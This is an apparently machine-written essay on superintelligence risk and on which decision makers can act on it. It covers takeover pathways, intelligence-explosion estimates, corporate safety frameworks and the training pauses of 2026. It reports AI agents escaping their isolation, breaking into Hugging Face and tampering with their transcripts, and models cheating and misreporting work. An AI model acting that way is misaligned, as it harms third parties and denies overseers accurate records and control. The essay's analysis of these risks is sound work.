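# Who can act on the risk from artificial superintelligence, and how to write a risk analysis for them

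## Superintelligence risk and the people who can act on it

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that greatly exceeds human ability across nearly all fields. Nobody has built one. Some researchers and heads of AI companies expect it within years, and some of them think it could cause a global catastrophe, even human extinction. Others think the idea is confused, or that the ordinary obstacles to adopting any technology will keep people in charge. Risk analysts try to work out how such a catastrophe could happen and how likely it is, so that the people with authority over the research can make better decisions. Those people include company executives, investors, chip suppliers, ministers and auditors, and their powers differ widely.

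### What counts as superintelligence, and as a catastrophe

Definitions of ASI differ in how broad the system's abilities must be. Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum, two risk analysts at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, have used two definitions. Their *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) requires an AI "significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects", while their *Risk Analysis and Risk Management for the Artificial Superintelligence Research and Development Process* (2017) requires only intelligence vastly beyond humanity's across a broad range of domains. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), a legal study, uses "almost all meaningful fields of activity" and treats such a system as still hypothetical. The difference matters because AI could become superhuman at mathematics or hacking long before it is superhuman at everything. Such a system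 could be dangerous without meeting the strictest definition.

The scenario in Barrett and Baum's 2016 paper has five steps:

1. People create a "seed AI" that can improve its own software or hardware.
2. The seed AI builds a more capable successor, which builds another in turn. This is recursive self-improvement.
3. The process produces one or more ASIs.
4. An ASI gains a "decisive strategic advantage", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for superiority great enough to allow world domination.
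5. The ASI uses that advantage in a way that causes a global catastrophe.

The fifth step does not require malice. In the standard illustration, from computer scientist Steve Omohundro, a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to win at chess keeps acquiring humanity's resources to play better, regardless of the harm to people. An ASI catastrophe is global harm, up to human extinction, caused by an ASI that people cannot stop. Barrett and Baum do not count humanity's loss of control over its own future as a catastrophe in itself. They acknowledge that others could disagree. If that loss does count, the risk is larger, because step 4 would be enough for a catastrophe without step 5.

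### How far today's systems are from it

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., September 2026) is the most recent thorough assessment. It has 22 authors, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and senior staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI firms. The paper examines how much of AI research is already done by AI. Anthropic reports that AI wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025, and that the share of its research work AI did by itself, with only high-level human supervision, grew from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. The best AI systems now finish research tasks that take experts hours to days, up from tasks of a few seconds in 2023.

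These are a company's measurements of itself, and AI's share of the code does not measure its share of the progress. The same systems disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misreport their work, and OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete. Chan and colleagues conclude that the productivity gains have not reached the level at which AI progress would become self-reinforcing, though newer systems are probably approaching it. They cite tentative extrapolations suggesting that AI could carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028. So something like step 2 of the scenario is partly happening, with people still involved, but nothing like steps 3 to 5 is.

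Loss of control is a separate matter from research speed. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026) lists three conditions that would all have to be met for it to happen: AI systems are capable of undermining human control, they tend to use their capabilities that way, and they are deployed where they have the opportunity. The report found early signs of the capabilities, mostly in laboratory experiments, where the models usually failed in basic ways or researchers caught them.

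That finding is now dated. In July 2026 OpenAI set roughly 1,200 of its agents to work on cybersecurity tests, each supposedly isolated from the rest. As Chan and colleagues recount, the agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without authorisation, broke into the AI company Hugging Face to get private information and tried to tamper with their own transcripts. The incident harmed a real company, but it fell far short of loss of control, which here means that a system keeps running outside its operator's infrastructure and resists every attempt to stop it.

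### The dispute over plausibility

The case for worry rests on a feedback loop in which better AI systems do more and better research, which in turn produces better AI systems. Software improvements can go back into the research almost at once. Whether the loop speeds up or slows down depends on how quickly good ideas get harder to find. In a simple model by Chan and colleagues, A is the quality of AI software, and AI does all the research, so the research workforce grows in proportion to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β), where λ measures how much extra research labour speeds progress and β measures how much harder each further improvement becomes. Progress accelerates when the ratio r = λ/β is above 1 and slows when it is below.

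Historical data on three subfields of AI give central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9. Using the averages of the underlying figures (λ = 1.40, β = 1.01), each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times faster than today after roughly 17 months.

That number is weak evidence on its own. The 90% intervals for two of the three subfields extend below 1, where the loop would die out. Computing power also grew quickly over the period behind the estimates, so some of the gains attributed to software may have come from hardware. If experiments must grow in step with the largest training runs (the computations that produce models), the limited data available suggest that no software-driven explosion is possible. Training runs can take three months or more, and nobody has good data on which research tasks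 will resist automation. Chan and colleagues describe all these limits themselves. They claim that a runaway is consistent with the evidence and that waiting for proof would leave no time to prepare.

The argument for catastrophe needs, as well as speed, the premise that a very intelligent system need not be benevolent. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that a Kantian tradition in philosophy denies this, holding that greater rationality brings better moral understanding. Defenders of the premise call it the orthogonality thesis, which holds that intelligence and goals vary independently. The same survey says that nobody has examined the assumptions behind the superintelligence story in detail. The 2026 work on feedback loops partly does so for speed, but it does not address benevolence. The more practical worry about benevolence is that as people do less of the research, they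 lose the chance and the expertise to notice faults, and a system with bad goals could pass those goals on to its successors.

The best-known doubters are two computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI to electricity and the internet, and describe it as a transformative technology that is still a tool people can and should keep under control. Their main argument is that a new capability takes time to affect the world. Narayanan's slides on the essay separate the invention of a method, its turning into products, and its diffusion, in which people and institutions slowly change how they work. They hold that in safety-critical fields diffusion trails capability by decades, because institutions and regulators set the pace. In their view, a clever system gains power only as people hand it over, and people can decline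 to do so. Narayanan said in a conversation reported by O'Reilly, the technology publisher, that recursive self-improvement would not be an exception.

One reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but argues that this doesn't show AI is continuous with past technologies. The logic is correct, but it gives no reason to expect a sudden change.

The disagreement is largely about whether AI has to spread through the economy before it becomes dangerous. Inside an AI company it hardly has to, because the company can use a better system for its own research without persuading a hospital or a regulator. Anthropic's move from 1% to 26% took about five months. The July break-in is also evidence against the idea that AI has only the access people choose to give it. However, Chan and colleagues concede that even superhuman AI might not speed up technology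 much, because physical experiments, supply chains and regulation take time. The doubters' argument therefore looks strong for the wider economy but much weaker inside AI companies.

*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) reports that over 133,000 people have signed the Future of Life Institute's statement on superintelligence. It sensibly adds that surveys of researchers show that many of them take ASI seriously, not that anyone will build it. For a risk analyst, the names on a July 2026 statement are more informative than these counts. Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, reports that chief scientists and co-founders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, warning of "a real risk" that capabilities will outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems. They also asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing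 automated AI development, which suggests that some of the people who could slow the research think they may need help to do it.

Analysts don't need to settle this disagreement before they start, because they can represent it as a range of probabilities. Barrett and Baum argue that the stakes justify attention even if the probability is low, though a low probability still affects which measures are worth taking. *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* (Brookings, 2025) recommends that policymakers focus mostly on more urgent AI risks while learning to understand the existential one. The events of 2026 make that split harder to defend, since an AI system breaking into a company is both an urgent problem and an early form of the existential risk.

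### Risk analysis and decision analysis

Risk analysis estimates what could go wrong, how likely it is and how bad it would be. Decision analysis uses those estimates to compare a particular person's options against that person's objectives. For example, if a house beside a river has a 2% chance of flooding each year and a flood would do £50,000 of damage to the building, a risk analysis would give an expected loss of £1,000 a year. That figure alone doesn't determine what the owner should do.

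Now suppose a flood barrier costs £400 a year and prevents three quarters of the damage. The owner would avoid £750 of damage a year on average and should buy it. A tenant with £4,000 of belongings in the same house would avoid only £60 a year and should not. The town council, unlike either of them, can raise the riverbank for the whole street. The right choice also depends on each person's objectives. An owner who would be ruined by a £50,000 bill might reasonably pay £1,200 a year for full insurance, even though that is more than the expected loss. The same chance of a flood can therefore lead to different recommendations.

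The same holds for ASI. Barrett and Baum's ASI-PATH model draws the routes to catastrophe as a fault tree, a diagram of how events combine to produce a failure. But analysts can give advice only after someone specifies who is making the decision, which options that decision maker has (doing nothing is always one) and what they want.

### Who can act, and what they could do

According to Barrett and Baum, the decision makers are the governments and non-governmental organisations active in overseeing ASI research, and anyone "sponsoring, conducting, or otherwise supporting" it. Their plain-language summary specifically mentions corporations, philanthropic foundations and individual researchers. They write that an analysis would ideally inform all of these people's decisions, but in practice analysts must concentrate on only some. They would like a single integrated model of the most important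 risk factors, but warn that it could not answer every question for every user.

They divide the available policies into three types. The first is regulation within a government's jurisdiction or a company, backed by treaties or trade agreements with those outside. Rules could restrict risky research, but they could also be expensive and hamper harmless work. Universal agreement and enforcement are unlikely, so risky research could continue where the rules do not apply.

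The second is covert action. Security agencies could secretly sabotage a dangerous project, as the Stuxnet computer virus reportedly did to Iran's nuclear programme. Barrett and Baum think this can slow a project at least temporarily. It could also provoke a public backlash, make the project's leaders more determined and prompt dangerous projects to hide.

The third family is funding from governments, companies or foundations for safety measures. Researchers do not agree on which measures would work, and some may take longer to develop than ASI itself, which would make them too late to prevent the catastrophe.

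Other people's actions can undermine all three families. Regulation suffers when researchers elsewhere carry on, sabotage when its targets respond, and safety funding when developers build superintelligence before the safety work is ready. The three families also predate the problem that Chan and colleagues put first in 2026, that outsiders cannot see how far companies have automated their own research. In 2017 Barrett and Baum worried about secret projects going unnoticed. Now a well-known company can pass an important threshold internally, and governments may have no rule requiring it to tell them.

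For practical purposes the decision makers fall into four groups, and each has its own levers, meaning specific powers over development such as stopping a training run or withholding chips:

- Developers are the firms that train AI models at or near the frontier of capability.
- Sponsors supply the money, chips or computing capacity without conducting the research.
- Governments make and enforce law, negotiate with one another and control security agencies.
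- Oversight bodies test, audit or review developers' work, from inside or outside government.

Some actors belong to more than one group. A government that pays for AI research is also a sponsor, and a company can train its own models while renting computing capacity to a rival.

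## Choosing the decisions the analysis should inform

An analyst needs to know which decision the analysis should inform, as well as which developer, sponsor, government or oversight body will make it, because an organisation makes many decisions and no single analysis helps with all of them. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that by the end of November Anthropic had postponed its next large training run, limited the internal use of one finished model and delayed the general release of new ones. The training decision depended on the company's security and on how reliably its models behave, while the release decision depended on how well its filters catch misuse. An analyst writing "for Anthropic" would have to guess which of these decisions the reader had in mind.

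The decision also determines how precise the analysis needs to be. In the earlier flood example, the barrier is worth its cost to the owner if the yearly chance of a flood is above about 1.1%, and to the tenant only if it is above about 13%. A hydrologist who spends a year narrowing the estimate from roughly 2% to between 1.5% and 2.5% would not change either one's decision. Barrett and Baum likewise value research on ASI by how much it improves decisions. An analyst who starts from a decision can ask which probabilities would change it, and a rough range may be enough. Starting from an organisation instead tempts the analyst to estimate the probability of catastrophe as exactly as possible.

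### The decision statement

A usable decision statement fits in a sentence. It specifies who chooses, between which options, by what date and on what evidence. For example:

> In January 2027, Anthropic's leadership uses the company's security and alignment results to decide whether to start pretraining its next frontier model, wait another six weeks, or wait until an outside evaluator agrees that the safety work is good enough.

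Pretraining is the first stage of training a model, and alignment means getting the model to behave as people intend. The example is still too vague, because "leadership" doesn't identify who makes the decision. Before going further, the analyst should find out which executive or board committee approves the run.

Barrett and Baum point out that there are often infinitely many possible actions, so the analyst has to pick a few, each representing an important class. Even the option of doing nothing isn't always easy to define. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the delay will continue if the company is not satisfied with its progress by January. Doing nothing might therefore extend the delay instead of letting training start automatically.

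The analysis should also state the limits of each option. Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research during the delay and expects to recover some, though far from all, of the lost time. Delaying the run by six weeks therefore delays the company's progress by less than six weeks, and an analyst who treats the two as equal will overstate the benefit.

The date of the decision limits how long the work can take. An analyst starting in early December has roughly four to eight weeks to finish an analysis for Anthropic's January choice. The analyst should also ask what evidence would change the decision maker's mind, because if none would, the decision has already been made.

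### Who can say no at each stage

A frontier model passes through six stages, and different people can refuse at each.

| Stage | The choice | Who can say no |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | Whether to pay for the work | Investors, lenders, foundations, governments that fund research |
| Computing capacity | Whether to supply chips or build and rent out data centres | Chip makers, cloud companies, export officials, local voters and planners |
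| Training | Whether to start, continue or stop the run | The developer, or a regulator with the legal power |
| Internal use | Whether staff and AI agents may work with the finished model | The developer, or a regulator with the legal power |
| Release | Whether customers get it | The developer, or a regulator with the legal power |
| After release | Whether to restrict or withdraw it | The developer, courts, regulators, companies that host it |

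A refusal stops a project only if nobody else can provide what was refused. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it listed on the stock market on 19 November, so a fund that declined to buy shares changed very little. But a training run cannot start without the developer's own approval.

Refusals at the early stages also work slowly. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, a 2026 briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, reports that American voters approved more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centres in the midterm elections. Those measures could constrain training runs years from now, but they won't affect a run that starts next month on machines already in place. Refusals at the late stages take effect quickly, but by then the model exists. Someone could steal it, and if the developer has published it for download, nobody can recall it.

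Internal use deserves more attention than it usually gets, because a regulator who can act only at release cannot stop a company from using the model for its own research before then. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants regulators to be able to block training and internal use as well as commercial release, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

### Five tests for picking a decision maker

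Once the analyst has a list of people who could refuse, five tests help to choose among them:

1. Authority: can they make this choice, in law or in practice, without someone else's consent?
2. Reach: what share of the frontier projects would the choice affect?
3. Time: can the analyst finish and the decision maker act before the choice closes?
4. Access to the facts: can they see the schedules, test results and incident records that matter?
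5. Willingness: is there a realistic chance that they will act?

Authority and time are nearly all-or-nothing. Someone with no power over a training run cannot delay it, however good the analysis, and neither can someone who reads the analysis after the run has finished. Reach is a matter of degree. Access and willingness can change, sometimes because of the analysis itself.

The hardest trade-off is between an audience's power to act and its willingness to do so. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes President Trump as bristling at anything that could hinder the AI industry. The AI Futures Project, a research group with no authority to impose a pause, wants AI research and development paused as soon as possible, according to Lifland's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026).

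Suppose there are five frontier projects, and an official could delay all of them but has only a 2% chance of doing so. If a good analysis raises that chance to 6%, it adds 0.2 delayed projects on average (5 × 0.04). The head of one company has a 40% chance of delaying one project, and the same analysis raises it to 55%, which adds 0.15. The official is the better person to write for, despite being far less willing to act. Writing for a campaign group that is certain to want a delay but has no authority adds nothing directly, though the group might show the analysis to the official.

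The choice of reader therefore depends on how far the analysis could move them, which is the number an analyst is most likely to get wrong. If the official's chance rises only to 4%, the gain falls to 0.1 and the company head is the better choice. Nobody can measure a difference that small, so an analyst who chooses a powerful but unwilling reader should have a specific reason to expect the analysis to move that reader, such as an official's public request for advice.

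### Who could delay a training run in January 2027?

Anthropic's delayed run is a convenient case because the company has announced it. The table applies the five tests to some of the candidates.

| Candidate | Authority | Reach | Time | Facts | Willingness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's leadership | Yes | One developer | Yes | Full | Some, for a short delay |
| Trump administration | Unclear | US developers | Doubtful | Partial | Low |
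| New Congress | Only by passing a law | US developers | No | Can demand documents | Higher among Democrats |
| Outside evaluators | None over the run | Developers that invite them | Yes | Good where invited | Varies |
| AI Futures Project | None | None | Not applicable | Mostly public | High |

Only Anthropic's leadership has the authority to act and can do so in time. Amodei has asked for a law that would let regulators block training, which suggests that no US regulator clearly has that power today. Chip and cloud suppliers could in principle refuse to provide capacity, but their contracts may not let them do so at a few weeks' notice.

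The Democrats who take control of Congress in January are keener on limits, but a law needs Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto. If every member votes, an override takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), another law firm's briefing, counts 256 Democrats elected to the House and 55 in the Senate. It expects them to use hearings, document requests and subpoenas, which need no new law. Congress could use these to reveal what Anthropic is doing and embarrass it into waiting, but not to order it to wait.

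Outsiders do worst on access to the facts. *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the critical newsletter techtrenches.dev, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the run begin. This is mostly right, though the newsletter also notes that Anthropic had told investors in October about a delay of more than a month, and that a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. That is decent evidence that the company moved the run, but it doesn't help anyone check whether the safety work is finished. An invited evaluator might be able to check this. Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit that studies AI capabilities, review internal data and interview staff this autumn.

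Anthropic has delayed once and says it may do so again. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He also regards a six-week delay as a substantial sacrifice, because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Since Anthropic might plausibly accept another short delay but not an indefinite one, the useful analysis for January weighs starting against spending a few more weeks on specific safety work.

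Who can act depends on what the action is. If the goal is to delay every US frontier training run in late 2027, Anthropic's leadership can't do it, because it controls only Anthropic's runs. Congress would have the power to delay them all and perhaps enough time, and Trump's veto would be the main obstacle.

### Decisions open in December 2026

| Date | Event | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| By 31 December 2026 | Companies in the White House accord hire external auditors | Who the auditors are and what they can see |
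| 1 January 2027 | New York's RAISE Act takes effect | How each developer complies |
| 3 January 2027 | The new Congress takes office | Which AI bills and inquiries come first |
| January 2027, day not announced | Anthropic checks its safety progress | Whether to start the delayed run |
| By 31 January 2027 | Accord companies set minimum internal controls | How strict the controls are |
| About 1 February 2027 | The US task force reports to Trump | What it recommends and whether he agrees |

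The last date is the least certain. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) dates the announcement to Sunday 4 October, and the Hindustan Times reports that the task force has 120 days to submit its report. The deadline is 1 February if the 120 days run from the announcement, but it could be later if they run from when the task force received its charter.

The New York date comes from an April 2026 legal briefing on Mondaq, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. The swearing-in date comes from ABC News' *House Democrats will start their majority focused on boosting healthcare* (2026). The two accord deadlines come from CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The accord, which six companies signed with Trump in September, is voluntary, so its deadlines are promises more than legal requirements.

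Several of these events are not decisions in themselves. New York has already chosen its rules, which Business Standard summarises as duties to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Many AI bills will probably follow the swearing-in, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026), but each will need its own decision statement. The old Congress may also restrict AI chip exports before it leaves, according to Crowell & Moring.

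The task force may be a better target than Anthropic's January check for an analyst starting now. The task force's reported charter raises the question of whether AI companies should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards. That question is specific enough to analyse, and an outsider can do much of the work without Anthropic's private test results.

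### Common mistakes

The easiest mistake to spot is addressing a recommendation to "policymakers", "society" or "the international community". Barrett and Baum write that "Society must develop ASI safety measures before it develops ASI". This is a reasonable description of the problem, but it would be useless as advice because no office could carry it out. Likewise, "policymakers should improve incident reporting" leaves unclear who should act. A better recommendation would be for the task force to choose, before it reports, between recommending a legal duty to report breaches, a voluntary scheme and no change.

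Analysts also confuse people who advise with people who decide. This confusion shows when they recommend that a body "ensure" something it can only advise someone else to do. The task force can recommend a reporting law, but Congress would have to pass it. An analysis of that law therefore needs one decision statement for the task force and another for Congress, with different dates and probably different evidence.

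A recommendation with no date is often about a decision that can no longer be made. It is too late to advise investors on whether to buy shares in Anthropic's listing, though the advice might still help them decide whether to keep the shares.

Some analysts build the model first and look for a reader afterwards. They typically give every reader the same estimate of the probability of catastrophe, then recommendations that would not change if the estimate were ten times higher or lower.

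## What the firms that build frontier AI can decide

A developer can slow a frontier model by instructing its own staff, whereas a government usually needs a law and an investor has to persuade the company. The developer's decisions are therefore the fastest way to change a project's course, but the people who make them can reverse them just as quickly.

### Five choices and who makes them

Only the developer can make these five choices directly:

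| Choice | Who usually makes it | What Anthropic announced in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting or stopping a training run | Chief executive, with senior technical staff | Next run moved from November to January |
| Using a new model internally | Chief executive, after an internal review | No capabilities research with a new frontier model for 14 days |
| Releasing a model | Chief executive, advised by safety staff | General release of newer models on hold |
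| Securing the model's weights | Security staff, within a budget that executives set | Highly restricted computing clusters |
| Giving staff and computing capacity to safety | Chief executive | More than 100 extra people moved to safety and security work |

Mathur describes the training delay, the clusters and the staff moves, and Business Standard describes the waiting period. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes the hold on releases. The middle column is simplified because companies rarely publish who approved what.

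Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, says that in February 2025 safety staff warned Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help someone make biological weapons. Rivals were about to release their own models, and Amodei was closing a funding round that valued Anthropic at more than $61 billion. He still ordered more tests, and the account mentions no board vote. After almost a week, the team concluded that the model was weaker than it had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late.

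Outsiders pay less attention to how firms use their own models internally, though internal use matters most for recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes a review before internal deployment among its measures against misaligned models.

The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards, so poor security can undo a decision to delay release. Anthropic says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. An analyst can't tell from that figure how many issues remain or whether a foreign intelligence agency could still get in.

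The staff figure has a similar gap, because Anthropic's announcement does not compare it with the number of people still working to make models more capable. Still, the dozens of people Anthropic had moved earlier came mainly from the teams that train and run its models. Moving them to safety work also takes labour away from capabilities, which hiring new safety staff would not do.

### From a capability threshold to a required action

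A safety framework is a developer's published policy for handling dangerous capabilities. The company names a dangerous capability and a threshold for it, tests new models, and applies the framework's safeguards to any model it judges to have crossed the threshold. The framework should also specify what the company must do if those safeguards aren't ready. The threshold can constrain development if the company must then stop, but not if it only has to file a report and can carry on.

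Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, sets a threshold for automated AI research that a model can cross in two ways. The first is that Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The second is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. Anthropic must see or expect progress at double both the rate it would expect without significant AI help and the fastest rate it has sustained without that help over at least three model generations. Automation must also be a plausible cause of much of the doubling, and the trend must point to further acceleration.

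Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. Suppose computing power for training and the efficiency of algorithms each triple every year. The effective scale of training then grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9 a year. A company at double the rate would achieve two years of that growth, a factor of 9 × 9 = 81, in one year. This is much harder than doubling each researcher's productivity, because twice as much research effort does not necessarily produce twice as much progress.

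Anthropic may be fairly close to the threshold. The Associated Press reports that METR estimated this autumn that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that help from AI explained much of the change. This does not establish that Anthropic has crossed the threshold, because well-specified tasks are only part of a model's abilities. METR's baseline also differs from the policy's, since the company was already getting some help from AI a year ago. But the gap is now small enough that whether Anthropic has crossed it depends on the choice of measure and baseline, which the policy leaves to Anthropic.

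Crossing the threshold would not oblige Anthropic to stop. It plans to research stronger security, log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for problems, assess its models' behaviour, attack its own safeguards, and publish the results with at least one outside review. It separately recommends a stricter standard for the whole industry, but says it cannot commit to it alone. Under that standard, a developer should make a strong argument that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by themselves, and that neither insiders, including the chief executive, nor even a team backed by a leading state could use or steal them to cause one.

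Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board can reverse the decision. A model rated "High" needs adequate safeguards before release. If a model is rated "Critical", OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified the safeguards for that level. OpenAI may loosen its requirements if a rival releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable protection, but it must say so publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

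Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 relies on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system's risks are acceptable.

| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The company's leadership | Chief executive or delegate, subject to the board | Internal governance bodies |
| Main requirement | Planned safeguards and published risk reports | Safeguards before release, or during development at "Critical" | An approved safety case before release and, for some abilities, before large internal use |
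| Must it stop? | No commitment to stop alone | Yes, at "Critical", until it has specified safeguards | Release must wait for approval, with no equivalent rule for training |

All three leave the decisive judgement with the company. The OpenAI column may be out of date, because Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) that the company was planning changes.

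### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Anthropic used to have a rule closer to OpenAI's. It had promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next risk level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI. The policy that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that promise. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor (*Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, February 2026).

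The change lowered no existing safeguard, but it turned some future requirements into recommendations for the industry, including RAND Security Level 4, a security standard meant to withstand most attacks by leading state hackers. In return, Anthropic added regular risk reports and a public roadmap of safety goals, which it says are not hard commitments.

Anthropic's reason is that the danger depends on what every developer does. If a careful company stops alone, the least careful companies set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the best models. This is a serious argument, and it would apply to a company whose absence made no difference to how fast the others moved. But every leading developer can use it, and if they all do, none of them stops, even if each would prefer that they all stop. Anthropic also says that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen",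 so it gave up the promise before it had been tested.

The company has retained some commitments that apply when it is confident that its competitors are following the same standards. In June, the newsletter techtrenches.dev criticized a similar pledge as one "that never has to be kept" because some rival would always refuse. That is a fair prediction unless a law or a verified agreement could bind the rivals.

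Anthropic had also changed a commitment before February's rewrite. In 2023 it promised to define its fourth safety level by the time its models reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that Claude Opus 4 had triggered third-level protections before the fourth level was fully defined. A spokesperson answered that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic later added that its policy did define capability thresholds for the fourth level, though it lacked the detailed warning signs originally promised. The policy has now had nine versions in under three years, five of them in 2026.

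Some revision of the 2023 policy is reasonable, because Anthropic could not have known then what 2026's models would do. But a policy that the company can rewrite before it becomes hard to follow is weak evidence of what the company will do at that point. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin, whose criticisms appear in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, points out that Anthropic wrote a separate, weaker framework to comply with the law, and that this framework has no binding provisions on internal use. An analyst should read the legal framework to learn what Anthropic must do, and use the voluntary policy to estimate what it will probably do.

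### Who can overrule the chief executive

OpenAI has the more explicit checks. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, controls the company through its power to appoint and remove directors, and the foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees safety across the business. Both arrangements rest partly on conditions that the attorneys general of Delaware and California set in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured its for-profit arm. Either attorney general could have gone to court over the restructuring, because attorneys general supervise charities and OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware and based in California.

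Under Delaware's conditions, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security questions. The committee can require safeguards and halt a release, even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. Its chair sits on the foundation's board and cannot also sit on the company's. OpenAI must also give the attorney general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

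The conditions explicitly give the committee the power to halt a release, but they do not spell out an equivalent power to halt a training run. There is no public case of the committee halting a release. Zico Kolter, its chair, told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee could ask OpenAI to delay a release until it had added safeguards, but he would not say whether the committee had ever done so. If the committee works quietly, outsiders may be unable to tell its successes from inactivity.

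Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust acts mainly by electing company directors. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* described the founders' plan in 2023 to hand control of the board to outside experts with only a limited financial stake in the company's success. The trust is designed to elect a growing share of the directors, and eventually most of them. Those directors could replace a chief executive who insisted on a dangerous training run. Since April 2026, according to Anthropic's list of policy changes, the trust can also request outside reviews of risk reports, approve the choice of reviewers and receive regular briefings. These powers help keep it informed, but none lets it directly veto a training run. No public account credits the trust with blocking a run or a release, and the reports on November's delay attribute the decision to Amodei.

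A board's decision can be reversed even when the board has clear legal power to make it. OpenAI's nonprofit board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave, and Altman returned within five days. Most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats. A board that wants to stop a training run against the chief executive's wishes therefore has to consider the aftermath, including whether enough senior staff would stay.

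### What staff can do

The 2023 letter worked because OpenAI could not run without the people who signed it. Employees have no formal vote, but they can restrain a company with the same threat to quit. The clearest recent case is GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI halted the model's rollout on 28 September over safety concerns its researchers had raised.

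The effect of resignations is less clear. Amodei's first essay on slowing down appeared after researchers with links to Anthropic had publicly resigned, according to The Tribune's *Must slow the pace down* (2026). The timing suggests that the resignations may have added pressure, but Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two other reasons: AI has been speeding up its own development since roughly the summer, and a more capable swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could do catastrophic damage. Researchers who resign can speak more freely, but they can no longer threaten to resign or see the test results.

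Recruits have some influence too. Amodei says he asks people who join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. He writes that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice once a few candidates have told them this. This is Amodei's account of his own strategy, and candidates have an obvious reason to tell a prospective employer what it wants to hear. The effect is still plausible for practices that demand little of a company, but a rival would probably not give up six weeks of training to win over a few recruits.

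### The pauses of 2026

The companies did stop things this year, which makes it possible to check the claim that they can restrain themselves.

| Pause | Trigger | What stopped | Length | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Hugging Face attack, and concern about GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability | Some reinforcement learning, and the largest planned run | Two weeks for the first, until 28 August for the second | Training resumed and Astra's release began on 3 September |
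| OpenAI, September | A model got onto the internet without authorisation | Training and evaluation of most of its capable models | No end date at the announcement | Restart conditional on extra safeguards |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | Researchers' concerns and poor results in internal tests | Planned October release | No end date at the announcement | Release shelved |
| Anthropic, November | No incident, according to Amodei | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Decision due in January |

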